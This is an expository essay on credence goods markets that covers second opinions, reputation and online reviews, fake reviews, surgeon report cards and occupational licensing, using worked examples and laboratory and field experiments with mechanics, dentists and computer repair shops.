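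The re-checks seem the most necessary part, because without them nobody could have calculated the bonus or caught a false reading. But Duflo and colleagues argue that the re-checks would have been a weak incentive if plants had still chosen their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would have helped an auditor get hired again. Assigning auditors at random would also have achieved little if the fee had not covered the cost of the measurements.

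The re-checks were possible because an engineer with the right equipment can measure smoke again a few days later. A customer has no instrument for checking whether her car needed a new cooler, so she has to ask another mechanic.

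## Asking for a second opinion

A second mechanic can protect the owner in two ways. He may tell her that a gasket is enough after the first mechanic has recommended a cooler. The first mechanic may also be more honest if he expects her to ask someone else. She only has to compare the two recommendations and be free to leave the first garage, which is difficult once it has taken her engine apart. She doesn't have to know anything about cars or garages' costs.

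### Why some cheating survives

If every mechanic were honest, no car owner would pay for a second diagnosis. But then a mechanic could overcharge all his customers without losing any, so complete honesty cannot last in a market where customers decide for themselves whether to check.

Suppose small and large problems are equally likely and every garage charges 4 more for a large repair than for a small one. Garages guarantee their work, so the car will run, but the owner cannot see which repair she got. Mechanics overcharge a share x of the owners with small problems. An owner who is quoted the high price can visit a second garage, but the time and trouble are as bad for her as paying another 0.4. She accepts whatever the second mechanic tells her, and he doesn't know that she has been elsewhere.

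Half of all owners have a large problem and hear the high price truthfully, while x/2 have a small problem and hear it falsely. The chance that a high price is false is therefore x / (1 + x). If it is false, the second mechanic will be honest with probability 1 − x, and the owner will save 4. Her expected saving from a second visit is

4x(1 − x) / (1 + x).

| Small problems overcharged | Chance that a high price is false | Chance that the second mechanic is honest about a small problem | Expected saving |
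|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 13% | 11% | 87% | 0.40 |
| 41% | 29% | 59% | 0.69 |
| 77% | 44% | 23% | 0.40 |
| 100% | 50% | 0% | 0 |

Visiting a second mechanic is most useful when a moderate share of mechanics cheat. If hardly any do, there is little cheating to discover, and if nearly all do, the second mechanic will probably repeat the first one's lie.

When mechanics overcharge for about 13% or 77% of small problems, the expected saving from a second visit equals its cost. Owners then have no reason to prefer checking or not checking, so some can check while others don't. At the right share of checkers, mechanics earn the same whether or not they cheat. Suppose a mechanic earns 4 on a small repair when he bills honestly and 8 when he overcharges. Cheating and honesty then pay the same if half of the customers he tries to overcharge stay. With 13% cheating, this happens when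 about 53% of owners who hear the high price go to a second garage. With 77% cheating, it takes about 81%, because more of his customers are already on their second visit and will accept any price.

In a third equilibrium, every mechanic cheats. Customers don't ask for a second opinion because any other mechanic would give the same false one, so a mechanic who cheats loses no customers.

The equilibrium at 77% is unstable. If a few more mechanics start to cheat, the expected saving drops below 0.4, owners stop checking, and soon everyone cheats. If a few stop cheating, checking becomes worthwhile and cheating falls towards 13%. Two towns with the same prices and distances between garages could therefore end up with very different rates of cheating.

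The expected saving never exceeds about 0.69. If a visit costs more than that, nobody checks, and the only equilibrium is one in which every expert cheats. If the cost falls from 0.4 to 0.2, cheating in the best equilibrium falls from 13% to about 6%, but it reaches zero only if the visit is free.

Insurance reduces what the owner saves by checking. If an insurer pays a quarter of every bill, cheating rises to 20% in the better mixed equilibrium and falls to 67% in the worse one. If the insurer pays half, the expected saving never exceeds 0.34, so nobody checks. Sülzle and Wambach (2005) analysed a similar market for medical treatment in *Insurance in a Market for Credence Goods* and found that changing the patient's share of the bill could either increase or reduce fraud.

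Agreement between mechanics doesn't show which equilibrium a town is in, because second opinions always confirm the first whether all the mechanics are honest or all of them cheat. The bills differ, since half of customers pay the high price when all mechanics are honest and every customer pays it when they all cheat. An insurer with many bills could notice this if it knew how common large problems were.

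The main lesson of this simple example holds more widely. Chiu and Karni prove that there is no equilibrium without fraud in their model, where customers differ in search costs and patience, and both are private information.

Search can also lead experts to specialise in different levels of service, as Wolinsky (1993) showed in *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services*. A garage that only replaces gaskets gains nothing by telling an owner that she needs a cooler, so she can go there first and try another garage if the mechanic sends her away. Wolinsky also found that search is more likely to discipline experts when visits are cheap, while reputation is more likely to do so when they are expensive.

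### When two opinions agree

The mechanics in the example always know what is wrong with the car, but real mechanics have to find out, and the owner cannot see whether they tried. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky (2003), in *Second Opinions and Price Competition*, isolate this problem by assuming that every possible repair costs the same and sells for the same price. A mechanic who has diagnosed the car then has no reason to lie about what he found, but a mechanic may still guess to save himself the effort of a diagnosis.

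In one model, the customer keeps asking experts until two recommendations match. There are infinitely many possible repairs, so two experts can agree only if both have done the work, and a lazy expert always loses the customer. But if every expert worked hard, customers would accept the first recommendation, and experts could then profit by guessing. So even in the best equilibrium, some experts guess.

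Pesendorfer and Wolinsky also find that price competition discourages effort, because an expert who earns little from a repair gains little from getting the diagnosis right.

Outside the model, agreement is weaker evidence because people can agree by guessing. Suppose that each of two mechanics makes a proper diagnosis half of the time and otherwise names a fault without looking. How much their agreement is worth depends on how they guess:

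| How a careless mechanic picks a fault | One opinion is right | Two matching opinions are right |
|---|---|---|
| At random from 100 equally likely faults | 51% | 99% |
| At random from two equally likely faults | 75% | 90% |
| Always the commonest fault, which 20% of cars have | 60% | 67% |

In the last row, a second matching opinion adds very little, because careless mechanics agree whatever is wrong with the car. Their errors are correlated, meaning they make mistakes on the same cases more often than they would by chance. AI advisers with similar training may be especially prone to correlated errors.

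A buyer who never learns the truth could still pay her advisers according to how their reports compare. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2019) analyses such contracts, which get the experts to monitor one another. In the simplest version, two advisers each receive 4 if they agree on whether a problem is small or large, and making a diagnosis costs an adviser 1. If one adviser makes a diagnosis, the other earns 3 by doing the same and only 2 on average by guessing. But both could say "large" every time and earn 4 each without diagnosing anything. The buyer would have to watch for advisers who give the same answer too often.

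Honest experts can disagree when the diagnosis is uncertain. *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets* (Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 576 students played experts and customers. Experts whose diagnosis was always correct followed it in 77% of cases, while those whose diagnosis was correct only 70% of the time followed it in 70%. Part of the gap may be sensible caution, since at an accuracy below 65%, ignoring the diagnosis and giving everyone the expensive treatment would have been more efficient.

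A third group of experts could buy accuracy, which ranged from a coin toss, which was free, to certainty, which cost 10 points. Certainty was worth its price to the expert and customer combined, but experts bought it only 14% of the time. They bought no accuracy 18% of the time, and did so more often when the customer was insured (21% compared with 16%).

Customers in this experiment could not get a second opinion, so we don't know whether one would have made experts more careful. But the accuracy figures show that a second opinion could be hard to interpret. Two honest experts who are each right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will disagree in 42% of cases, so a customer who hears two different diagnoses has no proof that anyone cheated her. When the two experts agree, they are right about 84% of the time.

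Better diagnosis does not necessarily solve this. In *Second Opinions and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Expert Markets*, Baumann and Rasch (2024) model experts who can be both mistaken and dishonest. In their model, when the uncertainty is about recognising small problems, more frequent fraud may cancel out the benefit of better diagnosis.

### Second opinions in the laboratory

Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2016), in *Second opinions in markets for expert services*, tested a market much like the one in the example, except that experts had to provide the treatment they charged for. They also could not undertreat, so they could cheat only by selling the expensive treatment to someone with a small problem. Fixed prices made this profitable.

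Experts overtreated significantly less when customers could pay for a second opinion. When Mimra and colleagues made second opinions cheaper, customers bought more of them, but overtreatment did not fall any further, which is not what the best equilibrium in the example would predict. Perhaps the experts responded more to customers' ability to leave than to the cost of leaving.

Second opinions raised efficiency only when they were cheap. Avoiding overtreatment saves parts and labour, but each extra visit takes time, and expensive visits can cancel the whole saving. The balance would be worse with overcharging, because a false bill wastes no parts or labour, so the visits that prevent it only add to the combined costs of customer and expert.

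Agarwal, Liu and Prasad (2019), in *Personal research, second opinions, and the diagnostic effort of experts*, tested a simplified version of Pesendorfer and Wolinsky's market, where the risk is that experts put too little effort into diagnosis. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, the chance to get a second opinion led to more trade, more correct treatments and higher efficiency, and cheaper search raised efficiency further. Customers who could instead do their own research before seeing the expert also did better than customers without any information. The German laptop owners did not benefit from bringing a guess from the internet, but a guess is much less useful than good information.

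### Telling real experts about a second opinion

Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel (2017), in *Health Services as Credence Goods*, sent one patient with the same X-ray to 180 randomly selected Swiss dentists. He had a spot of decay that had not gone beyond the enamel. Swiss guidelines recommend against drilling such a spot, and four dentists who advised the researchers agreed. Fifty of the 180 dentists, or 28%, recommended treatment anyway, at an average estimated cost of 535 francs.

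In about half of the visits, the patient said that he had uploaded his X-ray to a website where dentists give their opinion, and that he was still waiting for an answer. Dentists recommended needless treatment in 27% of these visits and 29% of the others. An experiment of this size could have missed a moderate effect, even a fall of ten percentage points, but there is no sign of a large one.

How busy the dentist was seemed to matter more. The chance that a dentist recommended unnecessary treatment was more than one percentage point lower for each extra day of waiting time for the next appointment. Dentists with free appointments may recommend more treatment to fill them, though busy dentists may also differ in other ways.

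A second opinion that a customer has yet to get is a vague threat to an expert, so Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021), in *On the value of second opinions*, had some customers tell German computer shops that another shop had already examined the machine. The researchers had destroyed two memory modules in each computer with a burst of excess voltage, so it would not start. Their IT department thought an expert should find the fault in less than ten minutes. One group of customers didn't mention another shop, a second said that another shop had diagnosed a hardware problem, and a third said that it had also called the problem irreparable, although the computer could be repaired.

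| What the customer said about the first shop | Shops | Successful repairs | Average price of a successful repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33 | 76% | €189 |
| It found a hardware problem | 34 | 68% | €212 |
| It found an irreparable hardware problem | 34 | 79% | €242 |

The differences in successful repairs are small enough to be due to chance. Shops charged about 20% more on average when the customer mentioned another shop, and the increase was clearest after the wrong diagnosis. Customers who mentioned only a hardware problem did not pay significantly more than those who said nothing.

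Bindra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a shop may assume that a customer on her second visit will accept whatever it tells her, as the owner in the worked example does. That example relies on mechanics not knowing which customers are on their second visit, and a customer who tells them loses that protection. The second is that a customer who repeats a wrong diagnosis shows that she knows little about computers. A third possibility is that shops thought they could charge more for repairing a machine that somebody else had given up on.

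Indian life-insurance agents reacted differently. Anagol and colleagues (2017) had some undercover customers say that another agent had already recommended a particular type of policy. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that this did not change the quality of advice overall, but advice improved when the earlier recommendation was a bad one. An agent may point out a competitor's mistake to prove that he is better. Or he may suggest something else simply because the customer has apparently not bought what the first agent proposed. When the first suggestion was poor, almost any change is likely to help.

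These results look much weaker than the laboratory results, but the field experiments made a different comparison. The laboratory compared experts who knew their customers could go elsewhere with experts who knew they could not. Swiss dentists and German repair shops always know that customers can leave. A dentist could have assumed that a patient might seek a second opinion, so his behaviour may already reflect that possibility before the patient mentions it. The field experiments therefore do not show how dentists would treat patients who had no alternative.

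The little evidence on that question is mixed. Rasch and Waibel found that German garages with many competitors overcharged less often, which they attribute to cheaper second opinions. In the Swiss study, however, the number of other dentists in the area made no significant difference.

The field experiments also did not test how much customers can learn from actually getting a second opinion. The Swiss results suggest that they may learn a lot. Since 130 of the 180 dentists recommended no treatment, a patient told he needed a filling would probably have heard the opposite from the next dentist. Even two dentists who both recommended fillings might have disagreed about where to drill, since the dentists in this group proposed between one and six fillings and named at least 13 different teeth. A second shop was also useful to the owner of the broken computer, because about a quarter of shops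 could not repair it.

### How a second opinion can make the first one worse

An expert who fears that his customer will take the diagnosis elsewhere can make it less informative. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a model by Alger and Salanié (2006) in which experts recommend the expensive treatment to everyone for this reason.

The uniform price of 5 from the standard model shows why. A mechanic who charges it earns 3 on small problems and loses 1 on large ones. If he tells an owner that her problem is small, she can go to a rival who offers to replace gaskets for 3, and he would lose his profitable customers and keep the unprofitable ones. But if he tells everyone that they need a cooler, owners with small problems don't find out that they could get a cheaper repair.

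If the owner can't see any of the repair, this lie wastes no resources, because the mechanic fits the gasket and charges her 5 as before. If she can see part of it, he has to do some unnecessary work to make the story convincing. Making second opinions cheap can therefore introduce waste.

Expensive diagnosis creates a related problem. In a model by Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009), experts compete with discounters who sell treatments at cost and give no advice. Experts recover the cost of diagnosis through the price of the cheap treatment. A customer who knows she needs only that treatment can buy it from a discounter, and the expert isn't paid for the diagnosis. To prevent this, experts sometimes keep customers uninformed by giving them too little treatment.

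Discounters can also tempt customers to skip the diagnosis. Obradovits and Plaickner (2023) model a market in which customers can buy a small treatment in case it works. Some buy treatments that fail, others search wastefully, and welfare can be highest when search is expensive.

A second opinion may also weaken an adviser's sense of responsibility. Sah and Loewenstein, in *Conflicted Advice and Second Opinions*, report four experiments in which advisers with a conflict of interest gave more biased advice when they knew a second opinion was available. They seemed to think about the decision more in terms of profit. Disclosing conflicts had a similar effect on the advisers who exaggerated the value of a jar of coins. In Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, the bias was larger still when advisers knew the second opinion would be poor, and smaller when they knew it would be good and easy to get.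 A company that adds a weak checker to keep its main adviser honest could therefore get worse advice from him.

### Second opinions in medicine

Second opinions in medicine often change the diagnosis or the treatment. MPR News' *Second opinions are often sought, but their value isn't clear* (2015) describes a review that found major changes in 10% to 62% of cases. Some American employers offer their staff second opinions from a company called Best Doctors, and more than 40% of nearly 6,800 of the company's opinions led to a change.

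A 2017 study led by James Naessens of the Mayo Clinic compared the diagnoses patients arrived with to their final diagnoses. The final diagnosis was distinctly different in 21% of cases and more precise in another 66% (KevinMD, *A physician's opinion on second opinions*, 2021). It was the same in 12% (MDLinx, *Do second opinions truly avert misdiagnosis?*).

These figures don't measure how often the first doctor is mistaken. People ask for second opinions, and doctors refer patients, mostly when a case is difficult or something seems wrong. A changed diagnosis is also not necessarily a better one. To find out, researchers would have to follow the patients to see whether those whose treatment changed did better than similar patients whose treatment did not.

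The second doctor may also not be independent of the first. Advisory Board (2022) reports a study by Elmore and colleagues in which knowing an earlier doctor's diagnosis considerably influenced pathologists' own diagnoses, in some cases leading them away from the correct answer. Elmore recommends hiding the first opinion from the second doctor if the aim is an independent opinion. The German computer owners would have had a different reason to withhold information, since the shops may have used it to raise the price, whereas the pathologists could be misled without gaining anything from it.

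A second doctor who hasn't seen the first diagnosis may have to repeat tests or may miss something the first doctor noticed. A patient could get some of the benefits of both hiding and sharing it by asking for an independent opinion first and showing the earlier diagnosis afterwards.

Some countries try to make second opinions cheaper. Since 2016, German law has allowed patients to get a free second opinion before certain operations that doctors are thought to recommend too readily, such as spinal surgery. In the worked example, a lower cost of checking reduces cheating in the best equilibrium. But even a free opinion takes time and causes the patient worry, and she has to decide to ask for it.

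Some Swiss insurers instead offer discounts of 10% to 15% to customers who commit to getting a second opinion before certain kinds of surgery. This deals with the original difficulty more directly, because these customers keep checking even when they expect the first doctor to be honest. If every owner in the example had to check every high price, a mechanic would lose by cheating as long as some of the others were honest. If all mechanics were honest, the checks would cost owners an average of 0.20 each, slightly less than the 0.26 they lose when checking is optional and mechanics overcharge for 13% of small problems.

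The checks would then almost never find anything wrong. If an insurer ended them for that reason, doctors would have their old incentive again.

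## Relying on reputation and customer reviews

To get a second opinion, the owner has to make another visit for every repair. Reputation can save her those visits, because she can rely on what earlier customers found out or on the mechanic's wish to keep her as a customer. But reputation keeps him honest only if customers can tell good work from bad, he can't escape his record by changing his name, and he expects enough future business to make honesty worthwhile.

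Most garages and surgeries have a lasting name and want more customers, but their customers usually can't judge the work by its outcome, since a car also runs after a needless repair. For the taxi passengers in Athens, the other two conditions were also missing, because they were unlikely to meet the same driver again or to recognise his taxi in advance.

### What a dishonest expert stands to lose

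In the standard model, at prices of 4 and 9, an honest expert earns 2.5 per visit on average, 0.9 more than he gets without a customer. Suppose a customer keeps coming back until a treatment fails and then leaves for good. If the expert gives her the cheap treatment for a large problem and charges 9, he gains 4 today but loses 0.9 for every later visit she would have made. He will therefore treat her properly only if he expects at least five more visits.

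If the expert overcharges a customer for a small problem, he gains 5, and she comes back because the treatment worked. He has no reason to stop, however many visits he expects, unless she eventually notices that all her bills are high. Reputation can therefore protect her much better from undertreatment than from overtreatment or false bills.

Reputation can fail to protect buyers even against undertreatment when both sides know which visit will be the last. If it is the twentieth, the expert has no future business to lose and will cheat, so the buyer won't come. The nineteenth visit then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier visit, back to the first. People in experiments do not seem to reason this far. In the 16-round market with 936 students, letting buyers recognise experts still raised efficiency when no other rule applied. But a mechanic who is about to retire,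 or whose customer is about to sell her car, does have less to lose by cheating.

Low prices also make a good reputation less valuable. In *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets*, Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) found significantly more fraud in the laboratory when experts competed on price than when prices were fixed, although experts could build a reputation in both cases. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report that under price competition, customers in the early rounds also returned more often to experts who had undertreated them. Showing customers how an expert had treated other people did not necessarily reduce fraud.

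A garage with a bad reputation can close and reopen under a new name, and a company can put a new AI model behind a familiar product name. An expert who keeps the same name may still expect to be forgiven. *Governance, Reputation, Crises and Recovery* (Noe, Rebello and Rietz, 2026) models firms that can repair a damaged reputation by reforming. In the model, the option to reform always weakens a firm's incentive to commit to good behaviour in the first place.

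### An old Subaru and forty garages

As a graduate student, the economist Henry Schneider drove his father's old Subaru to Montreal and had the mechanics of a Canadian consumer group inspect it. They found a small hole in the exhaust pipe, a blown taillight and several other minor faults (Leonhardt, 2007, *When Trust in an Expert Is Unwise*), so Schneider knew what was wrong with the car before he took it to any garage.

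He then took it to 40 garages. Before each visit he loosened the battery cable, which can stop a car from starting, and drained some of the coolant, which can ruin the engine. He told every garage that he had recently bought the car and that it had failed to start a few times, and asked for a thorough inspection.

Managerial Econ's *Should you trust your auto repair garage?* (2012) gives Schneider's early results. Thirteen of the 40 garages did not tell him about the loose cable, although he had described the trouble it causes. Twenty-nine did not mention the coolant. Ten recommended expensive repairs that the car clearly did not need, such as a new battery or starter motor. Pew Research Center's *Expert Opinions* (2007) reports that Schneider thought only 20% of the garages deserved a passing grade.

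Carelessness probably explains many of the missed faults, since a garage that overlooks low coolant cannot charge for topping it up. The starter motor diagnoses are more suspicious, but a mechanic who missed the cable might honestly have blamed the starter.

*Agency Problems and Reputation in Expert Services* (Schneider, 2012) tested whether garages served a customer better when they expected repeat business. At some visits the customer said he was new in town and looking for a reliable garage, and at others he said he was leaving town. More than half of the repairs in the study were unnecessary, according to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, and overtreatment and undertreatment were not significantly less common when the customer seemed likely to return. However, the garages charged likely repeat customers about 37% less for the diagnosis.

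Schneider's explanation is that garages compete for repeat business on what customers can see. A customer can compare a diagnosis fee with what other garages charge, but she cannot tell whether she needed a new starter motor. If the usual fee were $60, the discount would save her about $22, a small part of the price of an unnecessary starter motor.

The experiment was small, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in the repairs. The two stories may also have differed in ways other than the prospect of return visits. A mechanic might check a car more carefully if he thinks its owner is about to drive it a long way, which would hide some of the benefit of reputation. If many of the bad repairs were honest mistakes, a mechanic might have made them even if he wanted to keep his customer.

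### What reviews reveal about a repair shop

Kerschbamer and colleagues found that online reviews can be useful for credence goods. After their first round of visits to German computer shops, they looked up the shops' ratings on Yelp and Google. Shops had charged more for the same repair if they had more negative ratings, and less if they had more positive ones. Schneider's results suggest instead that reviews should be of little use, because the people who write them cannot judge the repair either.

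The researchers had not planned this comparison, so they tested it again in Berlin in 2017. They sent a laptop with the same loose memory modules to each of the 58 computer shops that had at least three reviews. This time, every customer told the same story and offered no guess about the fault. All 58 shops repaired the laptop. Those rated below the median charged 59.52 euros on average, compared with 43.48 for those rated above it. The difference is only just statistically significant, but in the direction they had predicted.

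The reviews show how little customers knew. One of the 58 shops claimed to have found a hairline crack in the main board and charged 199 euros for soldering it. A customer could not have checked the crack or the soldering, but could have reported that the staff were polite and quick. Two assistants read about 3,000 reviews of the shops and recorded the topics mentioned. More than a third of the reviews praised friendliness, a quarter reported a successful repair, and another quarter mentioned low prices. Unfriendly staff and failed repairs lowered a shop's star rating the most.

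Shops that treated customers pleasantly also tended to charge them fairly. Kerschbamer and colleagues cite personality research showing that honest people are also more agreeable. If that explains the pattern, ratings work because friendliness happens to accompany honesty, and they might work less well if dishonest shops learned to be friendly.

In the first round, the badly rated shops took the most advantage of a wrong guess or a high price limit. This suggests they were not simply expensive, since a shop that was would have charged everyone more.

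On eBay, sellers with better ratings tend to charge more for identical products, apparently profiting from their reputation, whereas the Berlin shops with better ratings charged less. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a good reputation may attract more new customers when the product requires trust, so that a shop gains more by protecting its reputation than by using it to charge more. They say this needs more research.

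The Berlin results need not conflict with Schneider's, because the two studies varied different things. Schneider changed what the garage could expect from the customer, and the repairs did not clearly improve. In Berlin the customers were all alike and the shops differed. Reviews can help a customer find an honest shop without making any shop more honest. Economists call the first a selection effect and the second a reputation effect, as in the title of Alysandratos, Georganas and Sutter (2022), *Reputation vs Selection Effects in Markets with Informational Asymmetries*. Selection works only while there are good shops to choose from. It does not help a customer who has to use the nearest garage, or one considering a shop too new to have reviews.

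Buyers find it harder to pick out good experts when good work can fail. *Uncertainty and Reputation Effects in Credence Goods Markets* (Schniter, Tracy and Zika, 2021) studies a laboratory market in which ratings did not make trade more efficient under uncertainty. This was partly because buyers gave low ratings to experts whose treatment had failed through bad luck, and high ratings to experts who might have sold them more than they needed. An expert who wants good ratings from such buyers has an incentive to overtreat them, like a doctor who fears a lawsuit.

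### Fake reviews

Yelp's software recommends some reviews and not others, based mainly on their quality and reliability and on how active the reviewer is. Kerschbamer and colleagues used this division to test whether doubtful reviews were also less informative. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their estimates, compare the price at a shop with one review of the given kind to the price at a shop with none. Negative reviews are those with one or two stars.

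| Reviews of the Berlin shops | Number | Average stars | One negative review | One positive review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, recommended | 241 | 3.94 | €17 higher | €12 lower |
| Yelp, not recommended | 825 | 4.28 | No clear difference | €10 higher |
| Google | 1,518 | 4.25 | No clear difference | €9 lower |

Shops charged more when they had more praise that Yelp did not recommend. One explanation is that shops willing to write or buy their own reviews are also willing to overcharge. Of the reviews that Yelp did not recommend, 76% gave five stars, compared with 54% of those it did. Google's reviews fell between the two, perhaps because Google was much more lenient towards companies suspected of faking reviews. The exact amounts are uncertain because there were only 58 shops, and nobody outside Yelp knows exactly how its software selects reviews.

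Fake reviews can also mislead customers about products they could judge after buying. Kerschbamer and colleagues describe an online experiment by Akesson and colleagues (2022) in which fake reviews led British participants to choose worse products. A banner warning of possible fakes, with advice on how to resist them, reduced the harm by 44%.

Language models have since made convincing fakes easy to write. In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng and colleagues, 2025), people asked to tell real product reviews from machine-written ones were right 50.8% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and language models did no better. Customers can therefore hardly protect themselves by reading more carefully. Platforms can also check whether a reviewer bought anything and what else the account has posted, and Yelp's software already takes a reviewer's activity into account. But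 these checks become weaker if someone can run thousands of accounts that behave like ordinary customers.

### When honest work looks dishonest

Reputation can even make an honest expert behave worse. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) imagine a mechanic whose customers can see his past repairs but not what the cars needed. Some mechanics are dishonest and replace every engine, so an honest mechanic who replaces a worn-out engine looks a little more like a dishonest one.

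Suppose a car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability. The right repair is worth 6 to the owner, and the wrong one costs her 10. An honest mechanic cares about her gains and losses as if they were his own. If honest mechanics always make the right repair, an owner should hire a mechanic as long as she thinks there is at most a 75% chance that he is dishonest.

Owners start out thinking there is a 50% chance that the mechanic is dishonest. That chance rises to 67% after he replaces one engine and to 80% after he replaces two in a row, at which point nobody will hire him again. A single tune-up proves that he is honest, because dishonest mechanics never do one. Suppose an honest mechanic has just replaced an engine and the next car needs a new engine too. If he does a tune-up instead, this owner ends up 16 worse off than if he had replaced the engine, but he can go on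 to provide later customers with repairs worth 6 each. He will choose the tune-up if he expects at least three more customers.

The owner of that second car can predict that an honest mechanic will give her a tune-up and a dishonest one a new engine, whatever her car needs. Either repair is wrong half the time, so she loses 2 on average and stays away. One engine replacement is therefore enough to ruin a mechanic, so an honest one will avoid even the first, and the first owner stays away too. If owners are less suspicious at the start, the argument takes more steps but reaches the same conclusion, provided the mechanic cares enough about the future.

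The result depends on each customer caring only about her own repair. If customers also expect to return, they have a reason to hire an unproven mechanic and learn about him, and Ely and Välimäki show that this can prevent the loss. According to Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) looked for bad reputation in laboratory experiments and found hardly any, though the benefits of reputation were also generally smaller than predicted. Perhaps the participants did not reason through as many steps as the model requires. Still, as in the model, it is dangerous to judge an expert by how often he recommends the drastic option, because he can improve that figure by withholding that option from people who need it.

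### Customers who want the wrong answer

Every customer can see whether their car passed a vehicle inspection. In *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, Hubbard (2002) studied emissions inspections in California, which private garages carry out. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Demand for a garage also depended on how often it failed other people's cars. Reputation therefore has a strong effect in this market, unlike among the garages Schneider studied.

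Reputation protects drivers from a garage that fails a clean car to sell a repair. But a driver whose car pollutes too much also wants it to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage she chooses. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

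A higher pass rate could also mean that drivers near many garages own cleaner cars. The customers' behaviour makes leniency more plausible, since a garage that loses drivers by failing them has a reason to pass them, and drivers with many garages nearby can easily switch. An overseer therefore needs to know whether an expert's customers want what she wants before she relies on his popularity.

### Report cards for surgeons

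Patients rarely see enough operations to judge a surgeon, so some American states publish report cards with the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital or surgeon. The report cards use measured results instead of customers' impressions. The states adjust the rates for how ill the patients were, because the best surgeons may attract the most difficult cases.

The adjustment for patients' risk is never perfect. Suppose a surgeon of average skill operates on 90 ordinary patients, each with a 1% risk of death, and 10 very ill ones, each with a 10% risk. On average, 1.9 of his patients will die. If the report card is based on a risk of only 6% for the very ill patients, his predicted number of deaths is 1.5, and he appears 27% worse than average. If he refuses to operate on those ten, he appears average, though his skill hasn't changed.

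Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, examined whether hospitals and surgeons selected their patients after New York and Pennsylvania introduced report cards. Using national data on elderly patients who might need heart surgery, they found that this had happened, though the report cards also improved the match between patients and hospitals. On balance, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

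Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, found that the Pennsylvania report cards also helped by showing surgeons how they compared with their colleagues, which some had misjudged. This benefit did not depend on patients choosing better surgeons. Surgeons responded four times as strongly to learning how they compared as to the prospect of gaining or losing patients.

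If a surgeon improves because he learns that he is below average, a hospital could give him his figures privately instead of publishing them. He might then have less reason to refuse risky patients, but patients couldn't use the figures to choose a surgeon. Whether published or private, figures that cover only the patients he operated on can't show whether he is turning others away, so someone also has to follow the patients he refused.

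## Licensing experts before they may practise

Under licensing, a board of experts judges a surgeon once, before he operates on anyone, and the law bars him from practising if he fails. The patient only has to check that he has a licence, whereas with a report card she has to interpret the results of his past operations herself. But the board has to know in advance what makes a good surgeon and be able to test for it.

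*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) reports that nearly 30% of American workers are now subject to licensing laws. More than 1,100 occupations, including shampooing customers in a hair salon, require a licence in at least one state.

### Screening, something to lose, and scarcity

The most familiar purpose of a licence is to keep out incompetent people. This works only if examiners can recognise ability and more able people do better work.

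A licence also gives an expert something to lose. Svorny (1997), in *Licensing, Market Entry Regulation*, considers this the best argument for licensing doctors. Suppose a licensed mechanic earns $20,000 a year more than he could in any other job, and has 20 years left to work. Ignoring interest, his licence is worth $400,000 to him. If he loses his licence for one false bill in a thousand, each false bill carries an expected loss of $400, which is more than most would bring in. If he loses it for only one in 100,000, the expected loss is $4. A large fine might deter him too, but he could escape it by going bankrupt or hiding his money.

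The mechanic's extra income lasts only while licences are hard to get, because newcomers would otherwise compete it away. So the threat of losing a licence depends partly on the third effect of licensing, making experts scarcer and more expensive. Scarcity also gives experts a selfish reason to support strict rules. When a state raises its requirements, it often exempts people who already have a licence, so they can charge the higher prices without doing the extra training.

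High prices can even make the work worse on average. Suppose 100 households need electrical work and each choose an electrician at random. Half of the electricians do the job safely 90% of the time and the other half 60%, so 75 homes end up safe. A licence that excludes the worse half raises the rate to 90% among households that still hire an electrician. But if higher prices lead 20 households to do the wiring themselves, and only two of them do it safely, the number of safe homes falls to 74. A study that followed only the electricians' customers would report that the share of safe jobs rose from 75% to 90%.

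### The case for a minimum standard

When patients can't tell good doctors from bad ones, all doctors have to charge the same fee, which reflects their average quality. The most able doctors can then earn more in another profession, and average quality falls when they leave. In 1979, Leland showed that a minimum standard can prevent this in some markets. Excluding the worst doctors raises average quality and therefore the fee, and the higher fee brings able people back.

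Suppose there are equal numbers of poor, good and excellent doctors. The care they give a patient is worth 2, 10 and 12, and in the same time they could earn 1, 2 and 9 in other work. Patients pay what the average practising doctor's care is worth. If all three kinds practised, the fee would be 8, and the excellent doctors would leave to earn 9 elsewhere. The last column of the table shows the total value of care minus what the doctors could have earned in other work, counting one doctor of each kind that practises.

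| Who may practise | Who does practise | Fee | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Poor and good doctors | 6 | 9 |
| Good and excellent doctors | Good and excellent doctors | 11 | 11 |
| Excellent doctors only | Excellent doctors | 12 | 3 |

Excluding the poor doctors raises the total gain from 9 to 11. Excellent doctors earn even more if they can exclude the good ones too, but the total gain then falls to 3. Leland warned that a profession that sets its own standard will probably set it too high.

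Leland's argument also relies on abler people having better alternatives. Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, examined the opposite case, in which opportunity costs fall as quality rises. Leland's conclusions then no longer hold, and licensing is not always desirable. In the example, a low fee would drive out the less able doctors first if they could earn the most elsewhere.

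### Midwives and maternal deaths

The effect of licensing on patients is hard to measure today because many specialists affect the outcome and most are already licensed. Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, therefore studied American births between 1900 and 1940. Early in that period, most women gave birth at home with one doctor or midwife, who was responsible for both mother and baby. Most states let anyone work as a midwife.

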